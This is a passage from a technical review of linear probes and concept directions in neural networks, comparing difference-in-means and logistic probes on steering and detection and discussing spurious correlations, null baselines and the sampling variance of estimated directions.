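The difference in means beat the logistic probe at both layers of both models. The average steering scores have no error bars, but each setting covered 500 concepts, so the overall lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap varied by layer. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the difference in means scored 0.322 and the logistic probe 0.108 at layer 20, compared with 0.158 and 0.099 at layer 31.

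Even so, the difference in means steered poorly compared with asking the model to include the concept. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, came closer to the results of asking. It trains one direction both to detect the concept and, when added, to make the model more likely to produce the example texts. This requires training through the language model, which takes more compute than fitting a probe to stored activations.

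AxBench scores also depend on how well the researchers set up each method. Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions without labels, scored only 0.165. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later used labelled data to select and name these directions and came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that had scored 0.615. Logistic probes may also have room to improve, since Shafran and Geva's probes steered better when restricted to directions that strongly affect the output.

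RAPTOR's steering results don't help to choose between a logistic probe and the difference in means. Gao and colleagues report 100% success at moving activations to a target probability, but they used the same probe to calculate the steering strength and to measure success. They also had a language model judge the sentiment of answers to 100 neutral prompts about films. RAPTOR changed the sentiment more than a method that models each concept as a distribution of directions, but this test did not include the difference in means.

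A single direction may be unsuitable for concepts with many values, such as animals or days of the week. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on six such concepts in four models. It added a score for variety to the three from AxBench, so a method that made every answer about dogs would score badly for "animals". In Gemma-3-1B, the difference in means as a single direction scored 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.16 between data splits. Five methods that combine several directions and start from the concept's average activation scored 1.54 to 1.59, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.13.

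The five methods were too close together to rank. They included a linear probe, PCA and a version of the difference in means that uses the differences between all pairs of values. They beat the single direction by much more than scores varied between splits. For days of the week, they scored 1.70 to 1.84 across the four models, while the single direction scored 0.55 to 1.39.

But MAxBench's comparison put the single direction at a disadvantage. The researchers used the same layer for all the methods in a given model and tuned the steering strength, but the training data and starting points differed. To steer, they replaced part of the activation with a random point from the concept's representation. For the five methods, these points lay around the concept's average activation. For the single direction, they lay around zero, and by the formula given, half of them would point away from the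 concept. Random points around the average, without any fitted directions, scored 1.39 in Gemma-3-1B, so much of the lead there came from the starting point. This baseline did much worse in the other models, which suggests the fitted directions matter too.

Appapogu and colleagues chose replacement because adding the direction made the answers much less varied. Their results are good evidence against using one direction to produce a range of values, but we can infer little from them about steering towards a yes-or-no concept.

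Steering with the difference in means can also fail for yes-or-no concepts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested it on 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions for each. All tests used layer 13 and, by default, the same steering strength. Braun measured how far steering moved the model towards the intended answer and how often it moved the model the wrong way.

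Two properties of the training data predicted steering success. The first is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the overall difference in means, the same kind of alignment that researchers measured for timestamps in photographs. If the pairs' differences point in very different directions, their average describes few of them well. The second is how well the two groups separate along the difference in means. Researchers can calculate both before any steering.

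Braun also built the training pairs with seven kinds of prompt. The resulting directions differed but steered about equally well overall, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one direction tended to be easy to steer with the others. Some behaviours may therefore be hard to steer with any single direction. Braun did not steer with logistic or LDA directions, so the thesis can't show whether they would have been more reliable.

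The table summarises the evidence for each job, all of it from open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

| Job | Best-supported method | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection on similar data | Logistic regression with a tuned penalty | Fairly strong: ahead of the difference in means in 34 of 36 combinations, though AxBench found a tie |
| Getting a similar direction from slightly different data | Difference in means | Moderate: 18 combinations, but the refits shared most of their examples |
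| Detection on new kinds of data | No clear winner; varied training examples help more | Weak: few direct comparisons, and results depend heavily on the dataset |
| Steering towards a yes-or-no concept with a probe | Difference in means | Moderate: clear leads in AxBench and LLaMA-2-13B, but almost none in LLaMA-2-70B |
| Steering across many values of a concept | Several directions around the concept's average activation | Moderate against a single direction; too weak to choose between fitting methods |

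## Can an accurate probe be wrong about what the network represents?

An accurate probe can be wrong about what the network represents. If most of the horse pictures in a dataset also show grass, a probe trained on that dataset can reach high accuracy largely by detecting grass. More pictures of the same kind won't correct this, because they reduce only the variation that comes from drawing a different random sample, which Wenkmann and Garreau studied. Even if the probe does detect horses, the network may have learned nothing about horses in training, or its output may not depend on what it learned.

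### Horse probes trained without horses

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how accurate a probe can be when its training set doesn't contain the concept at all. They started from the ResNet-50 probes for 148 kinds of object described earlier. For horses, the procedure was:

1. Train an ordinary logistic probe on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on more pictures without horses, and keep the first 50 that it wrongly classifies as horses.
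3. Train a second probe to separate these false positives from the original 50 pictures without horses.
4. Test both probes on the same held-out pictures, 100 with horses and 100 without.

Averaged over the 148 concepts, the false-positive probes were 74% accurate and the ordinary probes 81%, where guessing gives 50%. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room. High accuracy on held-out pictures is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents horses, since a probe trained without any pictures of horses can be nearly as accurate.

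The researchers also conclude that ordinary probes get much of their accuracy from spurious correlations. The accuracies and cosines can't establish this by themselves, because the false positives were chosen using the first probe, whose training set did include horses. Suppose that activations vary equally in all directions, that horses shift them along a direction v, and that the first probe's direction is exactly v. Some pictures without horses will still fall on the wrong side of the boundary. They differ from other horseless pictures only in how far they lie along v, so with enough of them the second probe's direction will also be v. The cosine between the two directions is then 1, and if the first probe is 81% accurate and the noise is normal, the second is also about 81% accurate. A first probe with exactly the right direction would therefore produce an even closer match than the one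 in the experiment.

The pictures themselves are better evidence. False positives for "car" tended to show roads and buildings, and those for "building" showed sky. The researchers also generated images to match each direction as closely as possible. The images for "car" contained vegetation and stretches of road, which became much fainter after the researchers removed the false-positive direction f from the ordinary direction v (both of length 1):

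v − (f · v) f

This subtraction is a crude remedy. It also removes any part of the car concept that the two directions share.

### How well do the probe types match the concept?

With timestamps, researchers could compare a direction with a known movement of the activations. For horses in ordinary photographs there is no such movement to compare with, so Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three other measures of *concept alignment*, the degree to which a direction captures the intended concept:

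- *Hard accuracy* is accuracy after replacing the background of each test picture with a random picture that doesn't contain the concept.
- The *segmentation score* uses the fact that a linear probe's score is a sum over positions in the picture. It is the share of the positive contributions that comes from inside the object's outline.
- *Augmentation robustness* measures how little the probe responds to a change that leaves the concept in place, such as flipping the picture, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background. If the change moves the activation by Δa, robustness is 1 minus the average of |v · Δa| / ‖Δa‖.

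They compared five types of probe. Two are familiar, logistic regression and the difference in means. The third, a segmentation probe, learns to predict the object's outline, position by position. The other two combine logistic regression with the segmentation probe, one by averaging their directions and the other by training on both losses at once. Each type also has a *pooled* version, which gives a feature the same weight wherever it appears in the picture. Each cell in the table gives the result for the ordinary version first, then the pooled one. All the probes used 50 concept and 50 reference pictures, and the results are averages over five repeats.

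| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% / 84.8% | 55.1% / 57.1% | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.94 / 0.96 |
| Difference in means | 80.4% / 82.3% | 53.5% / 53.9% | 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.91 / 0.91 |
| Segmentation probe | 63.3% / 72.8% | 59.0% / 60.7% | 0.23 / 0.23 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Average of logistic and segmentation | 83.1% / 84.8% | 57.1% / 58.6% | 0.19 / 0.21 | 0.96 / 0.97 |
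| Joint training | 81.5% / 82.1% | 54.4% / 54.7% | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.96 / 0.96 |

With new backgrounds, logistic regression and the difference in means were barely better than guessing. The segmentation probe did best, but it needs outlines for training, and its pooled version reached only 61%. Pooling raised hard accuracy for every type of probe.

The difference in means had the lowest hard accuracy, although it was the best method for recovering the direction of a timestamp. The paired timestamp pictures differed only in the timestamp, but in ordinary photographs the background changes with the object, so it becomes part of the difference in means. As the training set grew from 10 to 250 pictures per group, logistic regression became more accurate, but the difference in means stayed about the same. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, the one horse on a beach hardly changes the average, but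 logistic regression can shift weight away from grass to classify that picture correctly.

All three measures have weaknesses. Hard accuracy uses a threshold fitted to normal photographs. If pasting in a new background raises every picture's score above that threshold, accuracy drops to 50% even when horses still score higher than other pictures. AUROC would avoid this problem. The segmentation score has no obvious baseline. A probe whose contributions were spread evenly would get a score equal to the object's share of the picture's area, so 0.16 could be good for a small object and bad for a large one. Augmentation robustness is the least informative, because a random direction in about 100,000 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any Δa and scores about 0.997, higher than every probe in the table. A high value is therefore weak evidence for a direction, though a low value can count against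 it.

The directions were still somewhat useful. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues calculated TCAV scores for "dog" for all 1,000 of the network's classes. With every type of probe, the scores were around 0.7 for dog breeds and mostly near 0.5 for other classes, but some late layers showed no clear peak for dog breeds. Linear separability tends to improve in later layers, so the researchers attribute the missing peak to poor alignment and advise against choosing a layer by accuracy alone.

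### Same concept, different dataset

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) fitted directions for 32 concepts in the same scene-recognition network twice, using pictures from ADE20k and then from Pascal. The probes detected their concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, yet the two directions for the same concept were almost perpendicular. Their average cosine was 0.078 according to the paper's text and 0.087 according to its table. The cosine was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock".

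The researchers suspect that the cause is a difference in what the two collections contain. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of the ADE20k pictures. The researchers recommend using concept pictures that resemble the network's training data. Sampling variance may also contribute, and one could measure how much by fitting two probes to separate halves of one collection and computing the cosine between them.

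A trained classifier acts as a filter, so its direction also depends on whatever else varies in the pictures. Classifiers trained on different datasets can therefore have nearly perpendicular ceiling directions even if the network doesn't represent ceilings in two unrelated ways. "The ceiling direction" is an incomplete description without the name of the dataset.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show that changing only the reference pictures can change what a direction means. They fitted probes for medical concepts in a network that recognises melanoma. Accuracy rose from 50–65% to 60–75% when they replaced random skin pictures with pictures that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature. But the direction for "regular vascular structures" then had a positive cosine with only one other concept, its opposite, "irregular vascular structures".

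The researchers suggest that the shared reference pictures caused this, which makes sense. Both probes compare pictures that have vascular structures with pictures that have none, so both directions can represent the presence of such structures. A probe for regularity would have to compare regular structures with irregular ones. The TCAV scores didn't reveal the problem, because they were mostly consistent across layers and irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of medical probes gave meaningful scores.

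### Related concepts, layers and positions

To study related concepts in a controlled setting, Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on artificial pictures of coloured shapes. When colour and shape were independent, the directions for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association. When all red shapes were triangles, the directions had a small positive cosine similarity. When red and triangle always occurred together, the directions were nearly the same.

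In the second case, "red" also had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although that class isn't defined by colour. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so the researchers think it probably ignored colour and the score was misleading. But every red shape in these pictures was a triangle, so a network that used red as extra evidence for a triangle could have been just as accurate. Testing the network on red striped squares would distinguish the two explanations.

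Directions from different layers aren't interchangeable either. Let f be the function that computes a later layer's activation from an earlier one. Directions v₁ and v₂ in the two layers have the same effect if, for every activation a,

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

Nicolson and colleagues proved that, for a smooth f, this requires f to be a linear function plus a function that repeats with every step of v₁. Real layers are unlikely to have this form. In ResNet-50, some mismatch remained for stripes even when the researchers searched for the best possible v₂.

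TCAV scores can therefore conflict between layers. In the artificial pictures, "cross" seemed to raise the score for "solid red squares" at one layer and lower it at the next, although the shape probes were more than 93% accurate at both. The researchers measured how common this is by checking whether the scores at different layers fell on the same side of the score for random directions. For 23% of the combinations of concept and class in the artificial data, and 14% in ResNet-50, the scores at a quarter or more of the layers fell on the opposite side from the rest. The researchers recommend testing several layers. Each layer may represent a different aspect of the concept, so conflicting scores don't necessarily mean that one layer is wrong.

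Position matters when a probe has separate weights for each part of the picture. If the striped examples all have their stripes on the left, the direction represents "stripes on the left". Such directions can show that a network's response to stripes depends on where they are. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the direction for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while the direction for stripes on the right often did no better than random ones. A researcher who wants the probe to ignore position can pool the activations or flip some of the training pictures. Flipping made the probes in the melanoma study more accurate for black borders, black corners and rulers.

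### Is the accuracy higher than where nothing was learned?

A probe's accuracy also needs a baseline, and 50% is often too low. The simplest *null test* shuffles the concept labels, refits the probe and measures its accuracy on held-out examples. When the groups are the same size and the labels have no real connection to the activations, this accuracy averages 50%. A probe that beats this baseline has found something that predicts the label, but it may not be the concept itself. If horse images usually contain grass, for example, a probe that detects grass would also pass.

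*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a harder comparison for language models. A probe that recognises parts of speech accurately may only have memorised which words are usually nouns. The paper's *control task* gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "cat" might always be tagged as an adverb. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

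They tested this on ELMo, an early language model, with 45 tags. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 point on the real task is poor evidence that the activations contain anything the linear probe missed. Selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently than accuracy did. Linear probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than those on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but those on the second were more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

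Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), however, objects that a control task doesn't resemble natural language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell sharply when the activations came from a random model. Control accuracy, and therefore selectivity, depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

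### Testing against a randomised network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out a test that compares a trained network with random ones. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because they left out a correction for multiple comparisons, the standard analysis found "active" regions in its brain. For a probe, the test works as follows:

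1. Fit the probe to the trained network and record a result T, such as its held-out accuracy.
2. Make B copies of the network with the same architecture but new random weights.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on each copy, including fitting a new probe.
4. Count the copies whose result is at least T, and calculate

p = (1 + number of such copies) / (B + 1)

The smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), which occurs when the trained network scores higher than every copy. If training made no difference, all B + 1 results would come from the same distribution, so the trained network would have a 1/(B + 1) chance of scoring highest. Leaving out the 1s would give p = 0 for that result, even though it could have happened by chance.

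The smallest possible p is 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100. Testing many layers takes more copies. A Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so with 12 layers p must be at most about 0.0042. That requires at least 239 copies, even for a layer that beats every copy.

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each:

- For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the language model BERT did much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on the random networks.
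- For parts of speech, also in BERT, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, the paper used Pythia-160m, another language model, and kept its learned word vectors while randomising the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance. After passing through all the random layers, the figure was about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was clearly significant.

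Random networks do well because they don't erase their input. Even random word vectors differ from word to word, so their average over a review still depends on whether it contains "awful" or "wonderful". The sentiment result therefore means that this test, with 1,000 sentences, couldn't show that training had made sentiment easier to read, not that BERT has no information about sentiment. The paper similarly warns that much of the information about parts of speech is already available from the individual words, and that what matters is how much better the trained network does than the random ones.

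The choice of null determines what a researcher can conclude. Randomising all the weights tests whether training as a whole has an effect, while randomising all but the word vectors tests what the later layers add. The paper also suggests random rotations of the activations, but rotating them all in the same way doesn't change the accuracy of ridge regression or difference-in-means probes, so p would always be 1.

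The test doesn't detect spurious correlations. A trained image network has probably learned to recognise grass much better than a random one, so a horse probe that relies on grass would pass.

### Encoded but not used

Even if a network has learned a concept and a direction represents that concept, the direction may have no effect on the output. An activation can contain information from the input that later layers don't need, or information that the network has already used.

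*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports both kinds of mismatch in a vision transformer trained to count shapes. A vision transformer computes one activation for each patch of the picture, plus a *CLS token*, an extra activation that collects information for the final answer. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the count from these activations. They also used *activation patching*, which copies an activation from a run on one picture into a run on another, then continues the second run to the end.

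In the final layers, probes read the count from patches with an object at over 90% accuracy, but copying these activations into another run didn't change the answer. By then, the network no longer seemed to be passing information from the patches to the CLS token. Probes could read the count from the CLS token at about 90% accuracy from the middle layers on, but copying the token's activations changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that the network was still adding information to the token between the middle and final layers.

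The reverse also happened in the middle layers. Probes couldn't read the count accurately from the activations of object patches, but copying one of these activations from a picture with two objects into a picture with one could change the network's answer from 1 to 2. Low probe accuracy therefore doesn't prove that an activation is unimportant. The experiment covers one small network and 20 pairs of pictures, and it replaced whole activations, so it doesn't test any particular direction.

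In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a truth probe for the language model Gemma-2-9B using the 16,384 directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. They ranked these directions once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to it. Only 22 directions were in the top 200 of both rankings, though chance would give about 2.

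The researchers then removed some of these directions from the activations. Removing 16 that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing 16 that ranked high only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. Over five repeats with different data, the gap between directions high on both lists and those high only on the probe's was smaller (10.5% versus 5.9%).

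Some gap is unsurprising because one group was selected for its influence on the answer. A comparison without that advantage is more informative. Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 directions by combining their alignment with the probe and how active they were. Removing these directions changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for selection by alignment alone. A probe's weights alone don't show how much the activations vary along each direction, which is also why a filter can be a poor description.

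Other models show the same gap. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) could often recover a word's broader category from Qwen3-14B's activations, but changing the activations along the same directions only weakly affected the words the model predicted. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports probes on BAGEL, a model for text and images, that were at least 99.9% accurate even though interventions along their directions didn't have the intended effect.

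Intervening on an activation can give evidence that changing it changes the network's output, which a probe's accuracy can't. But it doesn't confirm that the probe's direction is labelled correctly. If a direction labelled "horse" also encodes grass, adding it to the activation may raise the network's score for "horse" because of the grass component.

An intervention that has no effect is also inconclusive, because a network can hold the same information twice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Setting A to 0 never changes the output, because B still holds the input, but setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. A researcher who tried only the first intervention would wrongly conclude that the output doesn't depend on A.

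### When correlated features are good enough

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that probe directions can also serve as feature extractors, and in that role a correlated feature is useful evidence. If the horses in a photo library usually stand on grass, a detector that uses grass will find more of them. Someone who only wants to detect horses may not care what the network represents or whether its output depends on horses.

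The reply is sound as long as the correlation persists. Suppose grass appears in 90% of horse pictures and 10% of other pictures. With equal numbers of each, a probe that detects only grass is 90% accurate. If the library then adds pictures from stables, so that only half of the horses are on grass, the probe's accuracy falls to 70%. Testing the probe on pictures of horses indoors and of empty fields would reveal this weakness. Held-out pictures from the original collection wouldn't, because they contain the same correlation.

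A useful detector still needs a baseline before its accuracy counts as evidence about the network. In AxBench, word counts detected concepts almost as well as the best probes did.

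## How much does an estimated direction vary, and why?

Refitting the stripe probe with another 120 random photographs changes its direction. How much it changes depends on the number of examples, how widely their activations vary and the training method.

### What can change the direction

Some sources of variation affect every method, and others affect only some:

| Source | Methods affected | What reduces it |
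|---|---|---|
| Which reference examples | All that compare two groups | More reference examples |
| Which concept examples | All | More concept examples |
| Wording of the prompts | All, in language models | More wordings, not more examples of one wording |
| Random seed, order of examples | SVM and logistic regression trained by stochastic gradient descent; contrast-consistent search; PCA with random pairs | Training until the direction stops changing, or averaging several fits |
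| Optimiser, number of steps | Mainly logistic regression without a penalty on separable data | A ridge penalty |
| Strength of the penalty | Ridge regression, LDA, SVM, logistic regression | Fixing it in advance; RAPTOR chooses it again for each sample |

The difference in means has only the first three sources.

Drawing new examples causes ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Changing the wording or the penalty can change the direction being estimated, so collecting more examples under the old wording or penalty won't remove the difference.

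The random seed probably matters little for a probe with a ridge penalty, because its loss has a single minimum. Wenkmann and Garreau tried several seeds for a probe on tabular data and, for each one, measured how much the direction varied as the reference examples changed. The amount of variation was nearly identical across seeds, but this doesn't show whether the direction itself depends on the seed. Testing that directly would require keeping the examples fixed, changing only the seed and comparing the directions.

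The wording of the prompts can change the estimated direction a great deal. Braun's seven kinds of prompt, which gave different directions for the same behaviour, differed only in whether they included the answer, whether they began with an instruction, and whether they contained five worked examples. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares directions built from prompts with different cues in the model Gemma-3 12B. Three of the directions had pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82, and a fourth was unaligned with the rest. Each direction came from a different layer, which may account for some of the difference.

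An estimated direction can also depend on who supplied the examples. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports emotion directions in a speech model, estimated from recordings by ten speakers. Directions estimated from five of the speakers and from the other five had a cosine of only 0.65 for "angry" and 0.60 for "happy". The "angry" direction from one half was almost as close to the "surprise" direction from the other half (0.60) as to the "angry" direction from that half.

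More recordings from the same speakers wouldn't help much. Suppose half of the variance in the activations comes from differences between speakers and half from differences between recordings by the same speaker. The mean of 500 recordings by five speakers is then about as precise as the mean of 10 recordings by 10 different speakers, one each. The number of examples in the formulas below is the number of *independent* examples, and related examples count for less.

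### The variance of the difference in means

For the difference in means, the variance has an exact formula. The mean of n₁ independent concept activations varies around the true mean μ₁ with covariance Σ₁/n₁, where Σ₁ is the covariance within the concept group. The mean of n₀ reference activations likewise has covariance Σ₀/n₀. If the two samples are independent, the covariances add:

Cov(v) = Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₀/n₀

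Schnoor and colleagues state this result in *Concept Activation Vectors*. It holds for samples of any size and doesn't require the activations to follow a normal distribution. Adding up the diagonal of this matrix gives the total variance

V = tr(Σ₁)/n₁ + tr(Σ₀)/n₀

where tr(Σ₁), the trace, is the sum of the variances of all the activation entries. V is the average squared distance between the estimated vector v and the true difference Δ.

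What matters for a direction is how large V is compared with the squared length of Δ. In many dimensions, the error v − Δ is usually almost perpendicular to Δ, so the squared length of v is about ‖Δ‖² + V. The cosine with the true direction is therefore

cos(v, Δ) ≈ ‖Δ‖ / √(‖Δ‖² + V)

Now let a second researcher draw new examples and compute v′. The errors in v and v′ are independent and almost perpendicular to each other, so the two vectors share only Δ:

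cos(v, v′) ≈ ‖Δ‖² / (‖Δ‖² + V)

The cosine between the directions estimated in two runs is the square of the cosine between either estimate and the true direction, so each estimate is closer to the true direction than to the other estimate.

In this example, an activation has 1,000 entries that are uncorrelated and have variance 1 within each class, and Δ has length 5. With 50 examples per class, V is 1,000/50 + 1,000/50 = 40. The expected cosine with the true direction is 5/√65, or about 0.62, and the expected cosine between two independent runs is 25/65, or about 0.38. The table gives the same quantities for other sample sizes. Accuracy is calculated for normally distributed activations and a threshold halfway between the true means.

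| Examples per class | V | Cosine with the truth | Cosine between runs | Accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 80% |
| 50 | 40 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 94% |
| 500 | 4 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 99% |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 99% |

With 50 examples per class, two researchers would each report a probe with 94% accuracy, yet their directions would be about 67 degrees apart.

A formula from Schnoor and colleagues shows how a poor direction can classify so well. It splits the variance of a probe's score into parts due to the new input and parts due to the error in the direction. In the example, the average score is 12.5 above the threshold for concept inputs and 12.5 below it for the others. Variation in the inputs along the true direction contributes 25 to the variance, and the error in the probe's direction contributes about 40, so the standard deviation is about 8.1.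 The average scores are therefore 1.55 standard deviations from the threshold, which gives 94% accuracy. Without the error in the direction, they would be 2.5 standard deviations away, and accuracy would be 99.4%.

The error lowers accuracy by only about 5 points because it is spread thinly over 999 irrelevant dimensions, where the noise of a new input partly cancels out. An error this large is acceptable when the direction is used only for detection, but not when the goal is to explain the direction itself, since most of the vector's squared length (40 out of 65) is error.

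Schnoor and colleagues checked their predictions on artificial data, a small time-series network and ResNet-18. For a "blue" probe in ResNet-18, the predicted distributions of scores closely matched those of test pictures. That test used random noise as the reference examples, which is easier to tell from blue pictures than ordinary photographs would be.

### Reading a cosine between two runs

A cosine can be far above chance and still indicate a poor estimate. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. This standard deviation is 0.016 to 0.020 for the language models in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, whose activations have 2,560 to 4,096 entries. In the 1,000-dimensional example it is 0.032, so a cosine of 0.38 between runs is 12 standard deviations above chance. That rules out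 pure noise, but it doesn't mean the runs found nearly the same direction.

Real activations are correlated, which makes the two cosine formulas less reliable for any single pair of runs, although the formula for V still holds. If ten directions carry nearly all the variance, the errors of two runs lie mostly in the same ten dimensions and can easily have a cosine of 0.3 or −0.3. The two runs may therefore agree much better or much worse than the cosine formulas predict.

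Language-model researchers often need fewer examples than the 1,000-dimensional case suggests. Braun computed a difference in means for each of 36 behaviours from 500 pairs of prompts, then recomputed it 25 times from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs. For most behaviours, the average cosine with the direction from all 500 pairs was above 0.9 for subsets of 100 pairs and above 0.95 for subsets of 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most behaviours.

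These cosines somewhat overstate accuracy, because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the full direction. The variance formula allows a rough correction. If the cosine with the full direction is 0.90 at 100 pairs, the cosine with the true direction is about 0.87, and the cosine between directions from two separate sets of 100 pairs is about 0.76. For such a behaviour, the difference between the two activations in a single pair typically has a cosine of only about 0.18 with the true direction, but the average of 100 such differences can still be useful.

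The directions also settled with fewer pairs for behaviours that were easier to steer. The formula suggests an explanation, since fewer pairs are needed when their differences point in similar directions and so have a small spread compared with the length of their average.

### The 1/N law for reference examples

A trained classifier has no such simple formula, because each example's effect on the direction depends on all the others. Wenkmann and Garreau derived a large-sample result for the usual situation in TCAV, where concept pictures are scarce and reference pictures are almost unlimited. They keep n concept examples fixed, draw N reference examples at random and let N grow. For logistic regression with a ridge penalty, let w_N be the fitted weight vector and w_∞ its limit. Their main theorem is that

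√N (w_N − w_∞) → normal distribution with mean 0 and a fixed covariance

If many researchers used the same concept pictures but each sampled their own N reference pictures, their weight vectors would form a bell-shaped cloud around w_∞. The variance of this cloud is proportional to 1/N (the *1/N law*), so using ten times as many reference pictures makes the variance ten times smaller and the width about three times smaller.

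The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The reference activations surround the average concept activation. Whichever way one looks from that average, some fixed share of the reference examples lies there.
- The classifier's constant term falls at the right rate to compensate for the growing imbalance between the groups.
- The weight vector settles down to a fixed limit as N grows.
- Extreme reference activations are rare enough. Normal distributions qualify, and so does any distribution with an upper limit on the size of activations.

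The theorem depends heavily on the third assumption, which Wenkmann and Garreau call central and checked empirically. It assumes that the weights converge and derives the rate and shape of that convergence. Under a further technical condition, the result becomes a statement about the variance itself.

The covariance formula also suggests why logistic regression may need more reference pictures than the difference in means. Reference pictures that resemble the concept get larger weights, and the variance depends on the squares of these weights, so a few pictures can dominate it. If the reference pictures' scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the weighted mean of 300 pictures is only as precise as an unweighted mean of about 110, or 37% as many.

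With fixed concept examples, the 1/N law is exact for the difference in means, whose total variance is tr(Σ₀)/N. The paper also proves a version for the hinge loss, but there the weights can shrink to zero, so their variance can fall without the direction becoming more stable.

### Tests on images, tables, text and multimodal models

The theorem lets N grow while the number of dimensions stays the same, but real probes often have more dimensions than reference examples. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the law holds in practice. Wenkmann and Garreau used between 10 and 300 reference examples, fitted 50 directions at each N and repeated the whole procedure ten times. They covered four kinds of data:

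- **Images:** striped, zigzagged and dotted textures in ResNet-50, with further tests in GoogLeNet, MobileNetV3 and a vision transformer.
- **Tables:** "male" and "female" in a small network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000.
- **Text:** positive, negative and neutral adjectives in a BERT sentiment classifier and in SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters.
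- **Images with text:** the same three textures in CLIP and LLaVA-1.5.

In all four, the total variance fell roughly as 1/N. To summarise the decline, the researchers fitted curves of the form a/N + b. The first term shrinks as N grows, while b is a floor that more reference examples don't reduce. Some of the fits were:

| Data and layer | Difference in means | Logistic regression | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
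| Images, ResNet-50, layer 2 | 7.24/N + 0.01 | 7.71/N + 0.10 | 3.01/N + 0.49 |
| Images, ResNet-50, layer 3 | 4.13/N + 0.00 | 5.58/N + 0.06 | 2.12/N + 0.54 |
| Text, BERT, layer 2 | 2.42/N + 0.00 | 4.02/N + 0.12 | 2.69/N + 0.22 |
| Text, BERT, layer 4 | 3.27/N + 0.00 | 4.27/N + 0.10 | 3.02/N + 0.30 |
| Tables, "male", a hidden layer | 9.19/N + 0.11 | 6.74/N + 0.28 | 4.63/N + 0.47 |

The difference in means follows the law best, as the researchers also note, and the hinge loss follows it poorly. For layer 2 of ResNet-50 at N = 300, the curves give a variance of 0.03 for the difference in means, 0.13 for logistic regression and 0.50 for the hinge loss. Nearly all of the hinge loss's variance is floor.

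Total variance depends on the vectors' length as well as their direction, so it compares methods fairly only if the vectors have the same length. The curves stay below or close to 1 even at N = 10, which is consistent with every vector having length 1. If so, the average cosine between runs is 1 minus the variance, and the three values above correspond to cosines of about 0.97, 0.87 and 0.50.

The floor can't come from the concept examples, because they were the same in every run. For the hinge loss, one likely source is stochastic gradient descent, which goes through the examples in random order. A decline slower than 1/N would also look like a floor over such a short range of N.

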